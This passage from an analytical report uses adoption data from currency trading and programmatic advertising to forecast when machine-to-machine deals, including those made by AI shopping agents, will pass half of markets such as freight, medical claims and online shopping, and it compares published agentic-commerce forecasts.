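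| | 2006–07 average | Autumn 2007 | 2017 | Yearly rise in log-odds, 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer on at least one side | 41.6% | 53.9% | over 95% | at least 0.28 |
| Computers on both sides | 4.8% | 8.3% | 60–65% | about 0.29 |

The first two columns come from Chaboud and colleagues. For 2017, Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes report that people accepted prices in about 15% of volume, posted them in about 25%, and were on both sides in less than 5%. Subtracting the human shares, with the overlap counted once, leaves 60% to 65% with computers on both sides.

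The two shares rose at almost the same speed, but the two-sided share started much lower. The one-sided share passed one half around the middle of 2007. At a constant 0.29 a year, the two-sided share would have passed one half in early 2016, more than eight years later. Both shares were rising faster during 2007, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 a year, so if the slowdown was gradual, the two-sided share passed one half somewhat earlier than 2016.

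A simple rule gives a similar lag. With equal sides and random matching, the one-sided share reaches one half when each side is 29% automated, and the two-sided share at 71%. The log-odds of those figures are −0.88 and 0.88, so

lag in years = 1.76 ÷ yearly rise in each side's log-odds

On EBS, each side went from about 31% automated to an average of 80% in ten years. The log-odds of automation therefore rose by 0.22 a year, which gives a lag of eight years. The rule doesn't work for online shopping, because the shops' side was automated from the beginning.

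Automation spread at different speeds even within one industry, according to the US regulator's futures data. Between 2014–16 and 2016–18, the log-odds of the machine-to-machine share rose by 0.07 a year in yen futures, 0.15 in corn, 0.24 in crude oil and 0.36 in live cattle. Yen futures were already 78% machine-to-machine at the start of that period.

At a logistic growth rate of 0.29 a year, the automated share of a market takes about 16 years to grow from 1% to 50%, or about ten years if it starts at 5%. At 0.65 a year, which is close to the early rate on EBS, growing from 1% to 50% takes seven years.

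### Why these are weak base rates

Currency trading and display advertising are in the sample because machine-to-machine transactions came to dominate them. Nobody seems to have a list of all the markets where companies tried automation, so the share of attempts that failed is unknown. The average speed among the successes is therefore a forecast of how fast a market will change if it changes at all.

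Broader studies of technology have the same problem. When cleaning the data, Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a complete S-curve, which leaves out those that failed early. Marchetti and colleagues assumed that a technology with a few percent of a market would go on to replace the older ones unless a newer one displaced it. They expected nuclear power to supply 6% of the world's primary energy by 2000 and to keep growing afterwards. It reached about 6% but then lost share.

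Two points are enough to determine a logistic curve, so the calculation produces a speed even when the real path has another shape. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), covers about 115 technologies and finds that their spread isn't logistic once the data include how intensively people use them. The two-sided share also measures use, because it counts deals rather than owners of software.

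The advertising figures depend on definitions too. MediaPost's *Programmatic Represented 52% Of Display Ad Spend In 2014* (2015) gives an industry estimate of 52% for 2014, seven points above eMarketer's. Both estimates put programmatic spending at about $10 billion, so they must differ on the size of the whole display market. Using 52% as the starting point lowers the rise to 2016 from 0.45 to 0.31 a year. eMarketer later raised its 2016 estimate from 67% to 73%, partly because of Facebook's earnings, according to MediaPost's *Forecast* (2016). With that figure, the rise from 2016 to 2020 drops from 0.25 to 0.18 a year.

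Between 2014 and 2017, the programmatic share of display spending rose by 33 points, while the share sold through real-time bidding fell. Real-time bidding made up 92% of programmatic spending in 2014, or about 41% of all display spending, according to estimates in MarTech. By 2017 it made up 44% of programmatic spending, or about 34% of display spending. Some of the fall may reflect the growth of ads on social networks, which EMARKETER counts as direct sales.

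Currency trading had an advantage that shops, truckers and insurers lack. A single company, EBS, ran the venue for euro-dollar trading between banks and decided who could connect a computer and how. Technical standards affect how fast technologies spread, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*, and EBS could set the standards for its venue.

Part of the rise in algorithmic trading on EBS also came from newcomers who had no habit of trading there manually. Chaboud and colleagues explain that about half of the algorithmic volume in 2006–07 came from hedge funds and similar firms, which until shortly before the study could trade on EBS only by computer. Shopping agents, by contrast, mostly have to attract people who already shop for themselves.

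How fast automation spread also depends on the starting date used. Banks used to phone one another to learn the current exchange rate. Electronic platforms arrived in the early 1990s and dominated trading between banks by the end of the decade, according to the Bank of Canada (2010). EBS first let computers trade in late 2003. Machine-to-machine trading reached half of euro-dollar volume roughly 12 years later, which was more than 20 years after the platforms opened.

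### Efforts that stalled

A digital freight broker can automate most of its work and still fail. Convoy, founded in Seattle in 2015, matched trucks with loads through an app. By 2022 it said it had automated more than 90% of the brokerage process, including pricing, tracking and payments to carriers, according to FreightWaves' *Convoy's shutdown exposes the desperate state of trucking*. Investors valued it at $3.8 billion that year. It closed in October 2023 after a four-month search for a buyer, according to Soper and Chapman's *Convoy, a Bezos-backed trucking tech company valued at $3.8 billion last year* (2023). Transfix, a rival, sold its brokerage business the following year (S&P Global, 2024).

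Automation didn't keep Convoy's customers from leaving. A carrier might consult a dozen brokers a day, and there were as many as 16,000 brokers at the peak, according to FreightWaves' *Convoy’s tech focus may have obscured importance of human element*. Convoy charged low prices to gain business and roughly broke even in good times. Then the freight market slumped, and a load that had earned a broker $300 earned about $150. Some industry executives also blamed a shortage of experienced staff who could solve problems, though a person close to Convoy disputed this.

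Convoy's closure is weaker evidence against the technology because DAT, which runs a load board, bought the platform in July 2025, according to Sacra. The 90% figure also referred to steps in a broker's work. Drivers using the app still had to decide whether to take a load, so Convoy had mostly automated the broker's side.

Voice shopping stalled much earlier. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast growth from $2 billion to more than $40 billion by 2022, according to BGR's *Sorry, Alexa*. That August, Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) cited a report that only 2% of Alexa speakers had been used to buy something that year, and that 90% of the people who tried didn't try again. Amazon disputed the numbers but gave no others. If the 90% figure was roughly right, it was a worse sign than the 2%, because the share of speakers used for shopping can't keep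 growing when nearly all the new shoppers stop.

Payments by AI agents through x402 also shrank during 2026.

### Whether AI agents should spread faster

Trading programs couldn't trade until a venue gave them access. An AI agent can fill in a web form or make a phone call, so it can start buying before sellers agree on a standard. Orders by shopping agents on Forter's network rose 197-fold in a year. For a very small share, growth that fast raises the log-odds by about 5.3, the natural log of 197, which is at least seven times the fastest yearly rise in the advertising or currency figures. But Meta's launch of Muse caused much of the increase. Another year at that rate would take agents from 0.4% of online transactions, the highest current estimate, to an implausible 44% or so.

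Software agents that use channels built for people raise the share of transactions automated on both sides only if software also responds at the other end, as it does at a web shop but not when the other party is a truck driver. Sellers can also try to block agents, as Amazon and some health insurers have done.

Agents' mistakes are the main reason to expect slower growth. Suppose a shopper needs two minutes to check an agent's choice and values that time at $1. If the agent makes one mistake in 200 purchases, skipping the check saves money only if a mistake costs less than $200. The shopper would then let the agent buy bin bags unchecked, but would still check its choice of a $2,000 computer that can't be returned. If the agent made one mistake in 5,000 purchases, the limit would rise to $5,000. As agents improve, they should therefore take over cheap purchases before expensive ones, so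 their share of purchases would rise sooner than their share of spending.

Rule-based programs make expensive mistakes too, and automated trading kept growing after Knight Capital's losses. But trading firms accept such risks because speed earns them large profits, while a shopper who skips the check saves only two minutes. AI agents are therefore likely to spread faster than trading programs did where purchases are cheap and the seller is already software. In freight and other markets where people still handle the other side, there is no clear reason to expect the two-sided share to rise faster than it did on EBS.

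## Which markets come first, and when

Most published forecasts of machine buying are based on faster growth than records of past automation suggest. Nearly all cover "agentic commerce", a loose term for purchases that involve an AI agent, and most include purchases that a person approves.

### What the published forecasts count

The firms that publish these forecasts gain when clients expect rapid change, though no outside sponsor is apparent for any of them. Edgar, Dunn & Company advises companies that process shops' card payments, and its *Acquirers should act now to position as agentic commerce native* urges them to prepare for agents. Juniper Research sells the data behind its forecast. Mastercard promotes Juniper's report, which ranks Mastercard first among providers of payment systems for agents. Hello Partner's *Agentic Commerce Users Could Reach 1.3 Billion Globally by 2031* reports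 Juniper's forecast for the value of agents' transactions, and Pipeline's *Agentic Commerce Transactions to Hit 120 Billion by 2031* reports its forecast for their number.

The software company commercetools credits another forecast to "Stripe and BCG", but Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did the research. BCG's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) bases its estimates on a survey of about 2,500 US consumers. A BCG partner presented them at Stripe's 2026 conference (Paddington, *The agentic shift*), which probably explains the joint credit. McKinsey's forecast, in *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025), combines US census data with assumed adoption rates. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports a forecast by the consultancy Bain, and the research company Gartner (2025) has made one for business buying.

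| Forecaster | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Edgar, Dunn | $2.9 trillion by 2030, or 29% of online retail | Purchases completed with an agent, including ones a person approves |
| Juniper | $8 billion in 2026, $3.5 trillion in 2031 | Purchases that agents decide on and make, for consumers and businesses |
| BCG | 55% of US online spending with an agent's help, 18% by autonomous agents, no date | Consumer spending, estimated from survey answers |
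| McKinsey | $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030, up to $1 trillion of it in the US | Retail sales of goods that agents "orchestrate" |
| Bain | 15% to 25% of US online retail by 2030 | Purchases that agents "initiate, influence or complete" |
| Gartner | 90% of business buying by 2028, over $15 trillion | Purchases that are "AI agent intermediated" |

Only Juniper's totals and BCG's 18% come close to measuring machine-to-machine deals, and BCG's autonomous agents may still ask for approval before paying. BCG's estimate also depends on what people say they would do. In its survey, 42% said they would let an agent do all the shopping for at least one type of product. In a 2025 survey by Bain, only 10% of US consumers had completed a purchase using AI, according to The Paypers' *Bain & Company issues report on consumer trust in AI-driven commerce*.

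Even Edgar, Dunn's 29% is well short of half. Mark Beresford, a director there, expects growth in agents' sales to slow after 2030 to about the rate of online shopping in general (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The shift to agentic commerce and its impact on the next decade*). Agents' share would then level off, possibly below half.

### Whether the numbers add up

Juniper's forecast has spending grow about 437-fold in five years, or 3.4 times a year. Edgar, Dunn expects growth of 185% a year from 2026 to 2030, which means multiplying by 2.85 four times. Working backwards from $2.9 trillion gives a starting point for 2026:

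$2,900 billion ÷ 2.85⁴ ≈ $44 billion

That is more than five times Juniper's $8 billion for the same year. Definitions could explain some of the gap, because Edgar, Dunn includes purchases that a person approves, which made up most agent purchases in 2026. But Juniper also counts business purchases, which Edgar, Dunn's retail figure leaves out, and that should narrow the gap. According to TechNode Global, Juniper has forecast $1.5 trillion for 2030, about half of Edgar, Dunn's figure.

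Juniper's starting point fits the holiday data better. Edgar, Dunn's forecast implies about $10 trillion of online retail in 2030 ($2.9 trillion ÷ 0.29). $44 billion is 0.44% of even that future total, more than twice Huxiu's estimate of agents' share of online spending in the 2026 holiday season. To get from 0.44% to 29% in four years, the log-odds of the share would have to rise by about 1.1 a year, compared with about 0.7 a year for the fastest rise in the currency and advertising records.

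Juniper forecasts 620 million purchases worth $8 billion in 2026, an average of $13 each. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, and at that price $8 billion would pay for only 37 million orders. Most of the purchases Juniper counts must therefore be much smaller than a typical shopping order, and some may be API calls.

Gartner's two figures for business buying, $15 trillion and 90%, imply a worldwide total of about $17 trillion. That seems low, since US merchant wholesalers alone sold roughly $5.7 trillion of goods in 2010, so the $15 trillion probably covers only part of the market. "Intermediated" could also describe an agent that compares three suppliers and leaves the choice to a manager.

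### Forecasts that have fallen due

Gartner (2015) forecast that by 2020 software agents "outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. It excluded ordinary trading programs because it considered them too closely tied to human institutions. Without them, the actual share in 2020 almost certainly fell far short of 5%.

Gartner (2016) forecast that smart machines would make 5% of online purchases in China in 2020. Nobody seems to have published the actual share. The forecast even counted orders that people placed by smart speaker, but 5% still looks far too high. In 2026, the highest estimate of agents' share of online transactions was 0.4%.

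In a third forecast, Gartner (2023) predicted that machine customers would make 20% of customer service contacts by 2026. In June 2025 there was no official data on its progress, according to CX Today's *50% of CEOs Have or Plan to Develop a Strategy for Machine*, and there still seems to be none. Consumers' AI agents make far fewer than 20% of contacts. The forecast could be right only if devices that report their own faults, which Gartner included, make up nearly all the rest of that 20%.

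Gartner did better at forecasting companies' use of AI. It expected AI to automate one in ten contact-centre interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%, according to Al Bawaba's *Gartner Predicts Conversational AI Will Reduce Contact Center Agent Labor Costs*. There is no industry-wide count for this either, but Klarna and other companies that publish figures report automating far more than 10%. Gartner's *How Machine Customers Will Impact Future Decision Making* forecasts that people will delegate at least 25% of purchasing decisions to machines by 2030. This forecast is about buyers again, and it is too early to judge.

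More recent forecasts about shoppers were also premature. In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that a major retailer would report that AI agents completed more than 5% of its online sales, and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. It graded this prediction a miss in October 2026. In January 2026, the technology investor Prosus (2026) forecast that a major retailer would report a 10% share that year, but none seems to have done so by early December.

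Beresford's shortest-range forecast did better. In May 2026 he expected fully autonomous shopping to emerge within six months, and products such as Allowance now let agents buy within preset limits. He predicted only that such purchases would exist, which is much easier to get right than their market share. The forecast of bot traffic erred in the other direction, but largely because the measure changed.

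### A forecast for any software

On the broad reading, the first markets are currency and share-index futures, where machine-to-machine deals already dominate by volume, and display advertising, where they already dominate by number and very probably by value.

Some slower financial markets have probably followed. Programs were on both sides of 29% of corn futures volume in 2016–18, and at the growth rate measured then, that share would have passed half around 2023. India's cash share market may be next. For machine-to-machine trades to pass half of that market, algorithms would need to do about 71% of all buying and selling, and they did 57% in April 2025. At the speed each side automated on EBS, they would reach 71% around the end of 2027, but it will probably take longer because individuals who trade by hand account for so much of the market. The probability that machine-to-machine trades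 pass half of the market by value is about 15% by the end of 2028, 35% by 2030 and 70% by 2035.

The next table covers the candidate markets. Its probabilities are judgements, as are the present shares where nobody has published a count. Each probability is the percentage chance that machine-to-machine deals will have passed half of the market by the end of the year shown, including the chance that they already have. The markets are in the US, except air cargo, which is worldwide. Value means the price paid, except in customer service, where it means the sum in dispute, and prior authorisation, where it means the cost of the care.

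| Market | Two-sided share in late 2026 | By number: 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | By value: 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New API purchases | 30–70% by number, under 1% by value | 60 | 75 | 85 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Medical claims | 30–80% | 60 | 65 | 80 | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| Reorders from manufacturers | 20–55% | 25 | 35 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Contract truckloads | 10–40% | 15 | 25 | 50 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
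| Air cargo at spot rates | 5–25% | 10 | 25 | 60 | 7 | 18 | 50 |
| Medical prior authorisation | 5–25% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Spot truckloads | 1–7% | 1 | 5 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Routine household goods online | under 1% | 1 | 4 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Negotiations with small suppliers | under 1% | 1 | 4 | 22 | under 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Consumer service requests | under 2% | 1 | 3 | 20 | under 1 | 2 | 12 |
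| All online shopping | under 0.4% | under 1 | 1 | 15 | under 1 | under 1 | 7 |
| Strategic supply contracts | near zero | under 1 | under 1 | 2 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |

By number of transactions, new API purchases are the most likely to come first, because an agent can make thousands of purchases in the time a person takes to open one account. By value, medical claims and reorders from manufacturers lead. Both use electronic message formats that are decades old, and machine-to-machine transactions may have passed half of either market years ago without anyone measuring it.

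Strategic contracts come last. They and small reorders are both procurement, so a single probability for procurement would describe neither.

### One estimate in full

The 15% for all online shopping by number in 2035 comes from four steps.

1. The starting share. The highest estimate of agents' share of online transactions is 0.4%, and people approved most of those purchases. If a quarter went through without approval, the machine-to-machine share is 0.1%, which has log-odds of −6.9.
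2. The base rate. At 0.29 a year, the average speed of two-sided trading on EBS, the share would take 24 years to reach half. At 0.65, close to the early speed there, it would take almost 11 years and pass half in 2037.
3. The adjustment for a faster start. Shops already sell by software and agents can use their ordinary web pages, so the share could grow tenfold in 2027 and fourfold in 2028, to about 4%. It would then need to gain 0.45 a year to reach half by the end of 2035. Programmatic advertising gained that much from 2014 to 2016, but slowed afterwards. The chance of growth this fast is about 40%.
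4. The adjustment for a ceiling. Fast growth isn't enough if shoppers want to make most purchases themselves or large shops keep agents out. The chance that the ceiling is above half by 2035 is also about 40%.

Multiplying the two chances gives roughly 15%. The probability of a majority by value is about half that, because shoppers are likely to delegate cheap purchases first. The probability for 2030 is only 1%, because the share would have to rise from 4% to 50% in two years, or by 1.6 a year in log-odds.

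The starting share is the least well-supported number, but the ceiling matters more. If agents already made 0.4% of purchases without approval, the date in step 2 would be two to five years earlier. If the ceiling were 40%, machine-to-machine transactions would never dominate, whatever the starting share.

### A forecast for AI agents only

On the narrow reading, a transaction counts only if an AI agent decides for each side. Probably less than 1% of deals in each market discussed here qualify. This reading also changes which markets come first, because shops, airlines and ad exchanges already sell well with rule-based software and have little reason to replace it. AI agents are more useful where people still bargain or explain a problem in words.

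| Market | By number: 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | By value: 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly negotiated ad deals | 1 | 4 | 22 | under 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Negotiations with small suppliers | 1 | 3 | 18 | under 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Consumer service requests | under 1 | 2 | 16 | under 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Medical prior authorisation | under 1 | 2 | 14 | under 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Spot truckloads | under 1 | 2 | 12 | under 1 | 1 | 10 |

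For the other markets, including financial trading, ad auctions and online shopping, the probability is at most 1% for 2030 and 5% for 2035, by either measure.

Ad deals come first because agencies and publishers are both companies with technical staff, and they have already tested agents on each side. In customer service, many companies' chatbots already run on language models, but agents on the customers' side are still missing. The chance that machine-to-machine transactions make up more than half of all transactions, by number, in at least one of these five markets is about 7% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. These chances are lower than they would be if the markets' outcomes were independent, because all five depend on the same things, such as trust in agents and rules on who pays for their mistakes.

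### The case for a different order

Online shopping could easily overtake freight and procurement. Its sellers are already automated, and a shopper can start using a free agent in minutes, while two companies may need months to connect their systems. Orders placed by shopping agents on Forter's network grew 197-fold in a year.

Routine goods would lead in that case. According to commercetools, J.P. Morgan expects agents to account for up to 25% of US online sales by 2030, mostly in low-risk categories such as groceries and subscriptions. Suppose routine goods make up 30% of online spending and 60% of what agents buy. At the 25% level, agents would then make half of online routine purchases by value (0.25 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5). If shoppers had also stopped approving those purchases, routine goods would be close to the threshold by 2030, ahead of spot trucking and perhaps air cargo.

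Human approval is still an obstacle to machine-to-machine buying. In BCG's survey, the factors people most often named as important for giving an agent full control were familiarity with the product (51%) and the ability to return it for a full refund (46%). Both favor products such as toothpaste and paper towels, but Meta's Muse still asks for approval before it pays through Link. Juniper also sees an advantage for business buying, because agents need to connect to only a limited number of purchasing platforms instead of a near-endless number of shops. It warns that companies will need to be able to audit and explain what their agents buy.

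The worked estimate assumes that agents will make about 1% of online purchases without approval by the 2027 holiday season. If the share is above 3% by then, the probabilities for household goods and all online shopping should roughly double. If it is below 0.3%, they should fall by at least half.

A law could move customer service up the list. The State of AI Report forecasts that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents by 2027. Such a law would stop companies from refusing agents, but customers would still have to choose to use them. Demand for human staff could work against this shift. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87% said companies that use generative AI for customer service must provide access to a person.

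### How to judge the forecasts

Company announcements shouldn't settle these forecasts, because an "AI-enabled" deal can still need a manager's approval. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* set a sensible standard for its own forecast by requiring a retailer to report purchases that agents completed, not sales that AI merely influenced. Settling a machine-to-machine forecast also requires evidence that nobody had to approve the purchase.

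| Market | Main reason for the forecast | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New API purchases | Agents buy often, while people sign up once | Agents' purchases from unrelated, identifiable sellers, compared with new accounts that people open |
| Medical claims | Both sides use standard messages | Counts of claims that no employee checked at the provider or the insurer |
| Reorders from manufacturers | EDI is widespread, but planners may check orders | A Census Bureau question about orders that nobody approved on either side |
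| Contract truckloads | Shippers already send offers by EDI | Counts of loads that one program offered and another accepted |
| Air cargo at spot rates | Airlines' side is mostly automated | Booking platforms' counts of shipments for which the forwarder's software chose the option |
| Medical prior authorisation | Insurers must offer APIs from 2027 | Counts of requests that software both sent and settled |
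| Spot truckloads | Most small carriers still decide by phone | A large broker's count of loads that no employee or dispatcher confirmed |
| Routine household goods online | Shops are ready, but shoppers must delegate | Payment records that mark purchases made with no human present |
| Negotiations with small suppliers | Few suppliers have a negotiating agent | Large buyers' counts of agreements that software accepted for both sides |
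| Consumer service requests | Few customers use agents | Counts of requests that a customer's agent settled without asking |
| All online shopping | Most shoppers want to approve purchases | The same payment records, for all orders |
| Strategic supply contracts | Somebody has to answer for the choice | A sample of signed contracts and their approval records |

Publishers' and agencies' records of who approved each order would show whether the forecast for directly negotiated ad deals was right. The narrow reading also requires evidence that a language model, rather than a fixed rule, made the decision on each side.

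Many of these counts may never be published. A forecast without one should stay open, even if everyone in the industry believes the market has crossed the threshold. The probabilities for markets that can be judged can be checked as a group. In the first forecast table, the 2030 probabilities by number of transactions add up to about 2.6, which is the expected number of markets, out of 12, that will have passed half by then. If six have, the probabilities were probably too low, and if none have, they were probably too high.
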